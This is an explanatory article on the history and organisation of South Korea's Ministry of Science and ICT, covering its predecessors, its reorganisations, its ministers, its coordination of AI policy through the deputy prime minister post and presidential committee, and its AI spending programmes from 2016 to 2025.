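# South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT: its origins, its ministers and the growth of its AI role

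## From separate science and telecommunications ministries to the Ministry of Science and ICT

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) is the South Korean ministry for science, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. ICT stands for information and communication technology. The ministry funds research, supports the state research institutes and makes policy for communications networks and their security. It has had a separate office for AI since October 2025. That month the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, took the rank of deputy prime minister, making MSIT one of only two bodies at that level, according to MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025). A reorganisation in December 2025 gave the research office a bureau for fields such as nuclear fusion, clean hydrogen and small modular reactors, and gave the network office a team to investigate hacking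 incidents, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Establishes Future Strategic Technology Policy Bureau*.

The ministry has had its current name since July 2017 and has combined science with telecommunications since March 2013. Before that, the government handled the two fields separately, and from 2008 to 2013 neither had its own ministry.

| Dates | Body | Field |
|---|---|---|
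| April 1967 to February 1998 | Science and Technology Agency | Science |
| February 1998 to February 2008 | Ministry of Science and Technology (deputy prime minister rank from October 2004) | Science |
| February 2008 to March 2013 | Ministry of Education, Science and Technology | Science, with education |
| December 1994 to February 2008 | Ministry of Information and Communication | Telecommunications and ICT |
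| February 2008 to March 2013 | No single ministry; four bodies shared the work | Telecommunications and ICT |
| March 2013 to July 2017 | Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning (MSIP) | Both |
| Since 26 July 2017 | Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) | Both |

### How a president redraws a ministry

Article 2 of South Korea's *Government Organization Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute translation, 1996) requires an act of parliament to set up a central government body and define its duties. It leaves most of the offices, bureaus and divisions within these bodies to presidential decree. A president who wants to create, merge, rename or abolish a ministry therefore needs the National Assembly to amend the Act, but moving bureaus within a ministry needs only cabinet approval. Cabinet approval can be much faster. The cabinet approved changes to MSIT on 23 December 2025, and they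 took effect on the 30th. The bill that created MSIP, MSIT's direct predecessor, spent about seven weeks in the Assembly.

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2020) table of contents for the Act as it stood in 2020 lists amending acts of 23 March 2013 and 26 July 2017, the dates on which MSIP and then MSIT were created. Every president from Kim Young-sam (who took office in 1993) to Moon Jae-in (2017) used the Act to change the government bodies for science, telecommunications or both. *A Study on the ICT Policy Governance in Historical Context* (Sung, 2017) found that reorganisation was unusually frequent in ICT compared with other fields. Sung interpreted the changes as responses to the conditions of each period, but doubted that they had fully achieved their purpose.

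### Science: from agency to deputy prime minister

A technology bureau inside the Economic Planning Board handled science policy from 1962, when the first five-year economic plan began. The government opened a separate Science and Technology Agency on 21 April 1967, according to *초심으로 돌아가 다시 한번 기적을* (2007), an essay by former science minister Park Ho-koon for the agency's fortieth anniversary.

Kim Dae-jung's government made South Korea's science agency a full ministry in February 1998, although some English-language references date the ministry from 1967. Korean law distinguishes a *bu*, or ministry, from a *cheo*, an agency of ministerial level under the prime minister, and the science body of 1967 was a *cheo*. In the 1996 text of the Act, Article 25 places it under the prime minister, and Article 29 omits it from the list of fourteen executive ministries, which includes Information and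 Communication. The English translation still calls the science body a "Ministry", which may be the source of the confusion. A later version of the Act from the Korea Legislation Research Institute lists science among the executive ministries.

The promotion changed less than the titles suggest. The head of the agency already sat in the State Council, South Korea's cabinet, and had a legal duty to coordinate other ministries' science planning under the prime minister's orders. The Act did not give the agency comparable control over those ministries' research money.

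That came in 2004, under President Roh Moo-hyun. The Assembly passed the change on 2 September, and on 18 October the science minister became a deputy prime minister, ranked above other ministers in order to coordinate them. A companion law put the state-supported research institutes under the ministry for planning, evaluation and resource allocation, according to RCA's *Rank of Korean Minister of ST Raised to Deputy Prime Minister* (2005), a notice from a regional organisation for nuclear cooperation. The largest new power was over the budget. According to Park Ho-koon, a new Innovation Headquarters could adjust and distribute the government's research spending, so other ministries' research plans now depended partly on a decision by the science side of government.

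Defenders of the system have pointed to this power ever since. Asia Business Daily's *Let Us Reinstate the Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology*, which argues for bringing the post back, credits the deputy prime minister with leading "growth engine" projects and getting ministries to cooperate on them. It quotes Jung Yoon, a former vice minister of science, who recalled that attendance was higher at the science ministers' meetings than at cabinet meetings. In a survey cited in the 2006 interview *미시경제정책의 총괄조정기능 강화해 나갈 것*, coordination across ministries ranked as the main achievement of the first two years, followed by larger and better-managed research budgets.

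Good attendance suggests that ministers took the meetings seriously, perhaps because money was at stake, but it is weak evidence that the research improved or the duplication stopped. Park Ho-koon, a former minister writing while the system was still running, was less enthusiastic than its later advocates. He praised the ministry's record over forty years, but wrote that it needed to plan and coordinate more actively and to give the country a long-term strategy. He also described the top graduate of a leading science university, who had just left for medical school, seeing no secure future in research. His criticisms don't show that the office failed, but he thought its work was unfinished.

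The next president, Lee Myung-bak, who took office in February 2008, abolished the post and merged the science ministry into a new Ministry of Education, Science and Technology.

### Telecommunications: one ministry, then four bodies

On the telecommunications side, Kim Young-sam's government enlarged the Ministry of Communications, which ran the postal service, into the Ministry of Information and Communication in December 1994. Yoon and Park (2018) explain in *Enhancing the ICT Policies in Korea* that the commerce ministry and the Science and Technology Agency had each held part of the ICT work until then. Supporters of the new ministry argued that one body could develop the field more systematically. Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet were spreading, and many South Koreans felt that their country should digitise early because it had industrialised late. The ministry lasted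 through two more presidencies, with visible results and favourable press coverage.

President Lee Myung-bak dissolved the Ministry of Information and Communication in 2008. His transition team argued that information technology was now useful in every field, so each ministry should handle it in its own. Yoon and Park also relay less principled explanations, that Lee had made his career in construction and that the first conservative government in ten years disliked a flagship ministry of its progressive predecessors. A better reason they note is that ministries could by then run their own digital projects.

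The Ministry of Knowledge Economy took over support for the ICT industry, and the Ministry of Public Administration and Security took over government digitisation and information security. Broadcasting and telecommunications went to the new Korea Communications Commission, and digital content went to the culture ministry.

The agencies' work soon overlapped. The commission and the public administration ministry built similar automated security systems, in 2008 and 2010 respectively. In 2009 the commission and the culture ministry each launched a plan to promote broadcast content, at 564 billion and 655 billion won. When the Ministry of Knowledge Economy announced plans for unlimited mobile data, it came into conflict with the commission, which regulated the operators. Such cases gave the next president an argument for reuniting the divided responsibilities.

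### Park Geun-hye's "Future Ministry"

Park Geun-hye took office on 25 February 2013 promising a "creative economy", in which science and ICT would produce growth and jobs. MSIP was meant to deliver it. In The Korea Herald's *Launching of Park’s pet ministry likely to be delayed until next month*, Chang Soon-heung, a nuclear engineer on the president's transition team, described the aim as new jobs and projects "through IT and science". MSIP's Korean name translates roughly as the ministry of future creation and science, which the press shortened to the Future Ministry.

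MSIP took over science from the education ministry and a wider range of work from the bodies that had divided up ICT in 2008. The Communications Commission handed over the promotion of broadcasting and telecommunications and the management of radio spectrum. The Ministry of Knowledge Economy handed over ICT research, the ICT and software industries and the postal service, and the public administration ministry handed over national digitisation and information security. MSIP was to start with more than 800 staff, about 300 of them from the commission and 250 from the education and science ministry, according to Korea Information Society's *More on the mega-ministry (미래창조과학부)* (2013), a post on a blog about Korean ICT policy.

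The reunion was still incomplete. The public administration ministry kept big data and the protection of personal information, the industry ministry kept software embedded in devices, and the culture ministry kept much of digital content. The commission also kept important regulatory powers, so one body now promoted ICT while another regulated much of it. In *규제와 진흥 관점에서 바라본 ICT 거버넌스 개편방향 연구*, Yoon, Lee and Park (2013) surveyed 32 ICT experts, who found promotion and regulation hard to tell apart and preferred to have both in one ministry, though some wanted an independent body for parts of broadcasting regulation.

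Disagreement over broadcasting also held up the bill. The main opposition, the Democratic United Party, accused Park of wanting to use the ministry to control broadcasters. According to Korea Information Society's *Agreement reached on new super ministry* (2013), the parties reached a deal 47 days after the bills were submitted. They agreed to set up a special committee on the neutrality of broadcasters, with equal numbers from each side and an opposition chair. Within days they were arguing about what they had agreed. Ser reported in *Stalemate postpones Assembly vote* that the ruling Saenuri Party wanted the commission to recommend who could run a terrestrial broadcaster and the minister to give final approval, while the opposition wanted the commission to have the final say. They also disagreed over whether cable operators would need the commission's permission to change their business.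 The Assembly called off that day's vote, and the amended Act took effect on 23 March.

The division of responsibilities between the ministry and the commission remained contentious. Most of the public institutions in the field came under the science ministry, and Digital Today later reported a complaint that this had made the commission's chain of command unclear. In September 2025 the Assembly abolished the commission and replaced it with a Broadcasting Media and Communications Committee, according to Asia Business Daily's *176 Out of 177 Lawmakers Present Vote in Favor, Bill Passes*.

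The deadlock also contributed to the loss of Park's first choice for minister, Jeong H. Kim, a Korean-born American businessman and former president of Bell Labs, the telecommunications research company. Kim withdrew on 4 March, before any confirmation hearing, and blamed the fight over the bill, as The New York Times' *American Won't Join South Korea Cabinet* (2013) reported. Jun (2013), in *Science, fisheries ministries still lack leadership*, instead attributed the withdrawal to pressure over Kim's dual citizenship and past work for a company with funding from the Central Intelligence Agency. A critic quoted by the Associated Press (2013) called the deadlock an "exit strategy". Both accounts can be true, since a longer delay also meant longer scrutiny.

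Ten days later Park named Choi Mun-kee, a professor at KAIST, the country's leading science and technology university. Opposition members of the Assembly also objected to Choi, saying that he did not understand the creative economy, which the ministry existed to promote, and alleging tax evasion and property speculation. The committee declined to endorse the appointment, but its opinion does not bind the president, who can appoint a nominee once 20 days have passed since the request for a hearing. Park appointed Choi in April.

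Choi Mun-kee stayed until July 2014. Choi Yanghee, a computer engineer from Seoul National University, then held the post for three years. During that term, the ministry responded to the Go program AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, and Park was impeached and removed from office a year later.

### What changed in July 2017

Moon Jae-in won the election that followed and saw little need for a ministry so closely tied to Park, but the reorganisation was much calmer than the one in 2013. This time the parties disagreed over which ministry should manage the country's water. After they postponed that decision, the Assembly passed the rest of the plan on 20 July 2017, as Kim (2017) reported in *Assembly approves government reorganization*. The changes took effect six days later.

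The reform removed "future" and "creation" from the ministry's Korean name, which now lists only science, technology, information and communication. The creative-economy work moved to a new Ministry of SMEs and Startups, which the same reform created from the Small and Medium Business Administration. In return, the science ministry gained an Innovation Headquarters, whose chief held vice-ministerial rank and reported directly to the minister, alongside the two existing vice ministers. Yoon and Park's count of the ministry's other units shows only modest changes, such as an increase from five bureaus to six.

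Most of the 2013 design survived, including the combination of science and ICT in one ministry and the awkward division of responsibilities with other ministries. In Yoon and Park's example of television, MSIT was responsible for television delivered over the internet, the Communications Commission for regulating channels, and the industry ministry for smart TV sets. Responsibility for radio frequencies was also split three ways, with the prime minister's office handling new ones.

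Yoon and Park also asked 184 officials from five of the bodies involved how well the arrangement worked. About three quarters agreed that the ministries' functions overlapped, and only 27 percent thought they coordinated effectively. The study grew out of a 2015 project, so some of the complaints may date from the MSIP years, and officials are unlikely to be neutral about who should hold which powers. But the 2017 reform did little to remove the overlaps. It also left the science minister without the rank of deputy prime minister, which the post regained only in 2025.

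## How the ministry is organised and how it coordinates AI policy

Three officials of vice-ministerial rank work under the minister. The First and Second Vice Ministers run MSIT's own programmes, and the head of the Innovation Headquarters reviews research spending across the whole government. The Second Vice Minister is responsible for AI policy. The minister, as deputy prime minister, coordinates that policy with other ministries, though a presidential committee and the president's staff also do much of this work.

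### The vice ministers and the Innovation Headquarters

The First Vice Minister oversees research policy and internal planning, with an office for each. The research office funds basic research and strategic technologies such as quantum computing and nuclear fusion, and the planning office handles the ministry's budget, legislation and staffing. The Second Vice Minister has three offices, for AI, ICT and networks. President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025 and that summer appointed Koo Hyuk-chae as First Vice Minister, Ryu Je-myung as Second Vice Minister and Park In-kyu as head of the Innovation Headquarters.

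The work of the Innovation Headquarters matters most to other ministries, because they receive most of the government's research money. The government's research budget for 2026 is 35.5 trillion won, and MSIT's share is about a third, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's survey of Lee's science policy, *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026).

Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology Reinstated After 17 Years* predicted that the minister's promotion would strengthen the ministry's control over research budgets. That control doesn't extend to other spending. Lee's government also moved general budgeting from the finance ministry to a separate body under the prime minister, so neither deputy prime minister now controls the whole budget.

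The Korea AeroSpace Administration, which opened in 2024, is a separate agency under the ministry. It was one of 55 organisations that presented their plans for the year to Bae over three days in January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily.

MSIT's head office has 801 posts. A draft rule of 11 November 2026 would raise the number to 807, but all six new posts would go to a gender-equality unit, as Ahn Se-jun (2026) reported in *과기정통부, '성평등정책담당관' 신설 추진⋯6명 증원·AI 조직도 손질*. The ministry took comments on the draft until 18 November. Wikipedia's figure of 2,007 staff is based on rules from 2019.

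### From an AI bureau to the AI Policy Office

MSIT has had a bureau for AI since about the end of 2019. Eom Yeol, a career official, became its head in August 2022, and Kim Kyung-man led it in 2024. In October 2025 the ministry turned the bureau into the AI Policy Office, with Kim as its first head. An office is the largest of the three levels of unit in a Korean ministry, so AI now has the same organisational rank as research, ICT and networks.

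Two director-generals divide the work, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister System for Science, Technology, and Artificial Intelligence Officially Launched*. The director-general for AI policy planning drafts national policy and the legal framework. This job includes supporting the AI industry, making AI safe and trustworthy, and training specialists. The director-general for AI infrastructure policy expands the supply of computing power, data and cloud services, and helps public bodies, companies and regions adopt AI, which the government calls AX, or "AI transformation". The first official therefore has to both promote the industry and write its safety policy, which may save time but could create conflicts.

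MSIT also set up six task forces for its main AI projects on 30 September 2025, the day before the new structure took effect. About 40 outside experts took part, according to *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim. The task forces covered public-facing services, scientific research, government, industry, training and infrastructure. Several of these subjects fall partly outside the AI Policy Office's remit, and scientific research is mainly the First Vice Minister's responsibility.

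Eom returned as head of the office on 21 September 2026. *'정책통' 엄열·'실행력' 김경만…국가 AI 컨트롤타워 실무 투톱 구축* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) describes the job as overseeing the ministry's main AI policies and projects, including Korean-built AI models and computing infrastructure. Kim Kyung-man moved to the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body for AI, to lead the officials who support its work.

### The reorganisation of October 2025

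Before the presidential election of June 2025, candidates from each main party called for a deputy prime minister for science, a post South Korea had not had since 2008. Asia Business Daily's *AI as a National Strategic Technology* set out the case for the post. AI had spread into every ministry's field, but the science minister lacked the authority to extend an AI strategy to them. Large projects also crossed ministry boundaries. A data centre, for example, needs specialised processors, electricity and data, and no single ministry is responsible for all three.

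The article also blamed weak coordination for South Korean companies' failure to take full advantage of the AI chip boom or to produce a competitive AI model. This claim is much harder to support, because companies made many of the decisions involved and a higher-ranking minister might not have changed them. The article itself cited a reason for caution, a 2021 study by the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning which found that repeated reorganisations had made science administration unstable and wasted expertise. The study recommended that the government keep whichever system it chose in place for longer.

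The reform took effect on 1 October 2025. South Korea already had two deputy prime ministers. The finance minister coordinated economic policy, and the education minister coordinated social policy. Lee's government took the rank from the education minister and gave it to the science minister, which left no deputy prime minister for social policy.

An MSIT official told Asia Business Daily (2025) that stronger AI policy was a core objective of Bae's promotion, and that most colleagues wanted "AI" in the new title. The president's letter of appointment instead used "Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Science and ICT". The higher rank also gave Bae more contact with the prime minister, Kim Min-seok, who met both deputy prime ministers on 2 October for the first of a planned series of talks on major issues.

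MSIT added a director-general for science, technology and AI policy cooperation, who works directly under the minister to help with coordination. Eom held this post before moving to the AI Policy Office. The draft rule of November 2026 would give a division-level post in the same field additional work from a separate AI strategy post that the ministry is abolishing, including researching AI policy trends and running a council on future strategy. The AI strategy post was an "autonomous" unit, a type that the head of a ministry can create without outside approval, as Kim Bong-su explained in *Ministry of Science and ICT Establishes Dedicated Organization for Quantum Technology*. Since its work continues elsewhere, abolishing the post is weak evidence that the ministry is retreating from AI.

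Bae coordinates policy mainly through the Science and Technology Ministers' Meeting, which he chairs as deputy prime minister. President Moon's government restored the meeting in 2018, President Yoon's dropped it, and President Lee's revived it. Its members include the ministers of finance, education, defence, the interior and industry, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The presidential secretary for AI and a vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee also attend.

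The eighth meeting, on 30 April 2026, gives an idea of the range. According to Asia Business Daily's report on the meeting (2026), the ministers approved:

- a plan for strategic technology projects, linked to more than 60 trillion won of research investment over five years
- the conversion of seven overseas ICT support centres into centres for AI companies
- an AI platform for research on new materials
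- a plan to use technology against drug smuggling.

They also discussed an AI work platform that the interior ministry was testing in four government bodies and planned to extend to 47. Bae said he would soon examine each ministry's progress with AI.

The reform probably gave MSIT authority to coordinate other government bodies on AI policy, although MLex wrote in its summary that the ministry could "direct" them. The meeting lets Bae control the agenda and regularly question other ministers, but they still run their own programmes. The president has also assigned a second body to coordinate them.

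### The presidential committee and the president's staff

The National AI Strategy Committee replaced the advisory National AI Committee of 2024 and took on more powers. A presidential decree of 4 September 2025 gave it three more tasks: setting a national vision and long-term strategy, coordinating policies and projects between ministries, and checking whether ministries carry them out. According to Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), the committee also grew from 45 members to 50, and from one vice chair to three, one of them a full-time member from outside government. The new members included the ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business.

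The committee also has a statutory basis. Articles 7 and 8 of the AI Framework Act cover the committee and its functions, and amendments reshaping the committee took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

| Body | Chair | Other members | Role in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Ministers' Meeting | Deputy prime minister for science | Ministers and other senior officials | Settles science and AI matters that involve several ministries |
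| National AI Strategy Committee | President | Ministers and outside experts | Sets strategy, coordinates ministries and checks their progress |
| AI officers' council | Senior presidential secretary for AI | Vice ministers and deputy mayors | Prepares and carries out AI measures across government |

The senior presidential secretary for AI and future planning, a new post on the president's staff, also handles other long-term issues such as population decline. Ha Jung-woo, a former head of AI research at the internet company Naver's cloud business, was the first to hold the post. The secretary chairs the AI officers' council and so can reach the vice ministers who manage AI in each ministry without going through MSIT.

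The arrangement relies on the same few people holding posts in several bodies. Bae and the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, are vice chairs of the committee. The committee and MSIT jointly issued the national AI action plan of February 2026, which also serves as the government's basic AI plan for 2026 to 2028. The committee drafted it over three months, in about 100 meetings and a two-day debate, and the AI officers' council also discussed it.

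The overlap grew in May 2026, when Bae took over as the committee's full-time vice chair while remaining minister. He replaced Lim Moon-young, who left on 12 May to run for the National Assembly. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리, 국가AI전략위도 이끈다…컨트롤타워 공백 차단* that Bae would also lead the steering committee, which meets every two weeks. Bae reviewed progress on the action plan at the first of these meetings, on 14 May.

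The review found 288 of the plan's 326 tasks on course and the other 38 in need of improvement, according to Asia Business Daily's report on the handover (2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the plan was less than three months old and the review began with 31 ministries and agencies assessing themselves, although experts from the committee's 13 subcommittees then checked the results. Bae was also in the awkward position of leading a body that had to judge Bae's own ministry.

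Ha took over as full-time vice chair in August 2026, and Lee Hae-min, then a Rebuilding Korea Party member of the National Assembly, became the new presidential secretary. According to Kim Dong-won, Bae runs the main AI policies and projects at MSIT, Ha coordinates work that involves several ministries, and Lee links the strategy to industry and public services from the president's office. However, Bae still chairs the Ministers' Meeting, which also coordinates work across several ministries.

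Kim Kyung-man's move to the committee in September could make cooperation easier, since Kim knows MSIT's projects well. It also partly brings back a problem from Bae's months as stand-in, because Kim managed the government's programme for Korean-built AI models and a plan for public AI services, and now supports the body that checks such programmes.

### Where responsibilities overlap

The clearest overlap between ministries is in the use of AI in government services. MSIT leads four AI tasks among the Lee government's 123 national tasks, covering infrastructure, wider use, advanced technology and public benefit (Kim Don-jeong, *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, 2026). A fifth, to make the government a leading user of AI, belongs to the interior ministry, which has reorganised its digital government office as an AI Government Office to support this.

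MSIT nevertheless gained its own unit for public AI services in 2026. A prime minister's directive of 30 July created it to build services quickly and to help public bodies adopt AI. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *정부 개발자 조직 '국민AI서비스혁신추진단' 신설…서비스 신속 개발 기대*, reports that the unit has 61 people, including 26 outside experts on fixed-term contracts. One of these experts is to lead it and decide what to build. Local officials who have completed the interior ministry's AI training course will join them, so the unit depends on cooperation between the two ministries. Foreign precedents include Britain's Government Digital Service, which is also a team of software developers inside government.

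In September 2025 a fire at a state data centre in Daejeon stopped 709 government computer systems, and full recovery took 95 days. President Lee told the National AI Strategy Committee to redesign how government information systems are managed, according to the committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). Giving the committee this job may have made sense because the systems served many ministries, but it also meant that the body responsible for checking others' work was designing a major reform.

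Budgets are another area of overlap. The committee advises ministries on new AI research projects for 2027 and looks for duplicate investments, so a ministry planning such a project may have to satisfy both the committee and the Innovation Headquarters. MSIT has a senior role in both bodies. The committee also plans to do the same for AI spending outside research, which the headquarters does not cover.

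### One strategy through the system: K-Moonshot

K-Moonshot, a national programme to use AI in scientific research, is an example of how these parts work together. MSIT put the programme's strategy to the National AI Strategy Committee on 25 February 2026, the day the committee adopted the AI action plan. MSIT's *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026) sets goals of doubling research productivity by 2030 and solving 12 national problems by 2035.

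For the first goal, MSIT measures productivity narrowly, by South Korea's share of the most-cited 1 percent of scientific papers, which it wants to raise from 4.1 percent in 2023 to 8.2 percent. This share measures influence, and a country could increase it by spending more on research without making each researcher more productive.

The 12 candidate problems, which MSIT calls missions, come from eight fields. They include developing drugs ten times faster, generating electricity in a small fusion reactor, building humanoid robots for housework and care, and creating an AI system that can do scientific research on its own. MSIT collected ideas from public research bodies and from an open call, which brought in 1,786 proposals between December 2025 and January 2026. The ministry then planned to consult experts and other ministries and settle the final list at the fifth Science and Technology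 Ministers' Meeting in March.

The committee thus considered the overall strategy, while the Ministers' Meeting was to choose the missions and follow their progress. Between the meeting and the researchers, the plan has three further levels:

1. Bae leads a K-Moonshot task force of researchers, companies and ministries, with a group for each field.
2. A team under the head of MSIT's research office supports it, together with two public research bodies. A separate council brings in the ministries of health, industry and climate.
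3. A programme director leads each mission, with power to plan projects, change their goals and decide whether they move to the next stage.

Although K-Moonshot is an AI programme, the First Vice Minister's research office manages it day to day. The programme also needs computing infrastructure, which is the AI Policy Office's responsibility, so the two vice ministers' staff have to work together. MSIT wants to set aside more than 8,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems, for scientific work. These would come from about 30 percent of the 8,500 in the next national supercomputer, at least 3,000 from the government's wider purchase, and at least 2,500 in facilities for biology and materials research.

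Funding is a harder test of the deputy prime minister's authority. K-Moonshot starts by drawing on the budgets of state research institutes and on ministries' existing projects. A programme director must consult another ministry before bringing in one of its projects. New projects were to receive priority consideration in the 2027 research budget, which involves the Innovation Headquarters. MSIT also proposed a special law, subject to the National Assembly's approval, to support the directors' unusual powers.

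## How AI grew in the ministry's work, 2016 to mid-2025

In early 2016 AI was one of many research fields the science ministry funded. By January 2025 it was the first item in the ministry's annual plan. Six ministers served during this period, and all but one were university professors of engineering or materials science.

| Minister | In office | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Choi Yanghee | July 2014 to July 2017 | Computer engineer, Seoul National University |
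| You Young-min | July 2017 to September 2019 | Computing executive at LG and POSCO companies |
| Choi Ki-young | September 2019 to May 2021 | Electrical engineer and chip designer, Seoul National University |
| Lim Hye-sook | May 2021 to May 2022 | Electronics engineer, Ewha Womans University; first woman in the post |
| Lee Jong-ho | May 2022 to August 2024 | Semiconductor engineer, Seoul National University |
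| Yoo Sang-im | August 2024 to July 2025 | Materials scientist, Seoul National University |

The ministers announced increasingly large sums for AI, but these covered periods of one to ten years and did not always include the same kinds of project, so a larger figure doesn't necessarily mean more money.

### AlphaGo and the first AI strategies, 2016 to 2018

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. The defeat shocked many South Koreans, and analysts warned that the country's developers were far behind those of the United States and China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*.

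MSIP published an AI strategy on 17 March, two days after the last game. The ministry planned to invest 1 trillion won by 2020, run a large research project of its own and support a new research institute led by private companies. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported that the government would fund the institute's main research projects only after the companies had set it up. Officials probably had much of the five-year programme ready before the match, since they could hardly have designed it in two days.

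In August a government strategy meeting on science chose AI as one of five fields for national growth projects and approved a 768 billion won AI project. Lee Dong-wook's *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on setting priorities for AI investment, describes fierce competition for the money among ministries and companies, some of which presented existing projects as AI. Later rises in reported AI spending may therefore also partly reflect relabeling.

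You Young-min became minister on 11 July 2017, two weeks before MSIP became MSIT. He had been chief information officer of LG Electronics and had run unsuccessfully for the National Assembly in 2016 at Moon Jae-in's invitation.

Minister You's main AI decision was the research strategy of May 2018, which had a budget of 2.2 trillion won up to 2022. According to OpenGov Asia, the money was for large projects in defence, medicine and public safety, for AI infrastructure and for six graduate schools. The ministry wanted to train 5,000 specialists, 1,400 as AI researchers and 3,600 to manage data. It admitted that South Korea was well behind China and the United States, but thought the country's large stock of data would help it catch up.

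A month before the defence projects, prominent AI researchers from abroad had called for a boycott of KAIST over its work on military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. They dropped the boycott after KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons.

The graduate schools outlasted the controversy, and by early 2025 South Korea had ten for AI and another nine that combined AI with other subjects. In 2018 the ministry still treated AI as one part of a group it called "DNA" (data, networks and AI), and spending on data grew especially quickly over the next few years.

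### A national strategy and a "data dam", 2019 to 2022

Choi Ki-young's research at Seoul National University included processors for neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI. Choi had been minister for seven weeks when President Moon promised a national AI strategy at a developers' conference on 28 October 2019. The ministry had been preparing for one since June, in 13 consultations with about 150 experts. The cabinet adopted the strategy on 17 December, and MSIT set up its AI bureau during the same process.

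The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains 100 tasks for ministries. MSIT was responsible for computing power, AI training data and much of the research, while the interior ministry was to open up public data and the small-business ministry was to bring AI into factories. The goals for 2030 included up to 455 trillion won in economic benefits and a rise from tenth to third place in a world ranking of digital competitiveness. The government also wanted to let companies try new AI products before it regulated them.

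In 2019 the government rated South Korea's AI technology at 82 percent of the American level, and its strategy aimed to reach 95 percent by 2030. By February 2025 the government's rating had risen to 88.9 percent, about halfway to the target but still below Europe's 92.4 percent. These ratings depend on judgement, and they can't show how much of the improvement came from the strategy.

The budget for data, networks and AI rose from 1.16 trillion won in 2019 to a planned 1.71 trillion in 2020. Longer projects included an AI cluster in the south-western city of Gwangju, with 393.9 billion won over five years for a data centre, research and start-ups. In January 2020 Choi's ministry also announced about 1 trillion won for AI chips up to 2029, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *[Ministry of Science and ICT Report] Training 1,000 AI Professionals*.

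The Covid-19 pandemic then brought AI into the government's plans for economic recovery. In June 2020 MSIT received 832.4 billion won for its share of the Digital New Deal, a programme to create jobs by investing in technology. The Asia Business Daily reported that the largest project, at 292.5 billion won, was for AI training data. A month later the government expanded the programme to 58.2 trillion won by 2025 and promised 900,000 jobs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Data Dam' Launch*.

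The ministry's main AI project was the Data Dam, which collected data for companies to use, as a dam collects water. The ministry paid organisations to prepare training data and release data they already held, and gave smaller companies vouchers to buy data or AI services. The project received 644.9 billion won in 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Visible Results of Data Dam Led by AI*.

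By 2021 the ministry was reporting that use of the data had risen from 20,000 cases in 2019 to 370,000, and paid transactions from 249 to 4,971 (Koo, *Data Usage Increased 17 Times in 2 Years Through 'Data Dam'*). The number of companies specialising in data or AI had more than tripled, to 2,117. These figures show that companies wanted the data, but they start from a very low base and don't measure whether the data led to better products. Some of the new companies would have appeared without the project, since demand for digital services rose during the pandemic.

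The government also issued its first official guidance on AI ethics during Choi's term. In its 2019 strategy, it had promised ethical standards in line with the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It adopted the standards in December 2020, basing them on human dignity, the common good and the proper purpose of technology. In May 2021, as Choi was leaving, the ministry followed them with a strategy for trustworthy AI. The standards were voluntary, and there were no binding rules for AI in general until the AI Framework Act.

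Lim Hye-sook had worked at Bell Labs and the network equipment company Cisco before becoming a professor. As minister, Lim mostly continued the existing AI programmes and expanded their funding. MSIT planned to spend about 1.35 trillion won in 2022 on the Data Dam and other parts of a second Digital New Deal, about a third of the ICT budget, according to Cha's *1.35 Trillion Won for 'Data Dam' Construction... One-Third of ICT Budget Invested*.

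### Lee Jong-ho: chips, ChatGPT and a smaller research budget

President Yoon Suk-yeol appointed Lee Jong-ho minister in May 2022. Lee was known for his work on transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips. He soon started the K-Cloud programme to get South Korean AI chips into data centres, which was meant to reduce dependence on foreign processors and give the country's chip designers their first large customers. A later part of the programme has a budget of 403.1 billion won for 2025 to 2030, and the ministry chose the first 17 research projects for that part in April 2025.

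AI did not yet dominate the ministry's plans. In December 2022, a month after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the ministry announced its work plan for 2023. The plan opened with 25 trillion won for strategic technologies by 2027 and support for the space industry, according to Oh's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Foster Strategic Technologies and Future Industries*.

The ministry responded to ChatGPT on 14 April 2023 by announcing 390.1 billion won for very large AI models that year. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Invests 390.1 Billion Won in Super Large AI* reported that the ministry would build up data equal to 150,000 books by 2027 and introduce the models in specialised professions and government offices. In September, Lee announced another 909 billion won for 2024 to bring AI into welfare, health care, education and culture, according to The Asia Business Daily's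 *Promoting Industry Growth through 'Nationwide AI Normalization'*.

The government published its Digital Bill of Rights the same month. The non-binding charter covered matters such as fair access to digital technology and protection from its risks. MSIT later used it as a basis for digital inclusion policy and for South Korea's contributions to OECD and United Nations talks.

#### The research budget falls

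While Lee was promising more money for AI, the government was preparing to cut total research spending. It fell about 15 percent, from 31.1 trillion won in 2023 to 26.5 trillion in 2024, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Lee's ministry had to defend the cut and carry out much of it through its Innovation Headquarters.

In June 2023, Yoon had called for a complete review of research spending, complaining that the government shared out the money with too little regard for merit. Officials also blamed "cartels" that protected their members' funding. They said a leaner budget would let the government concentrate on fields such as AI, biotechnology and quantum technology.

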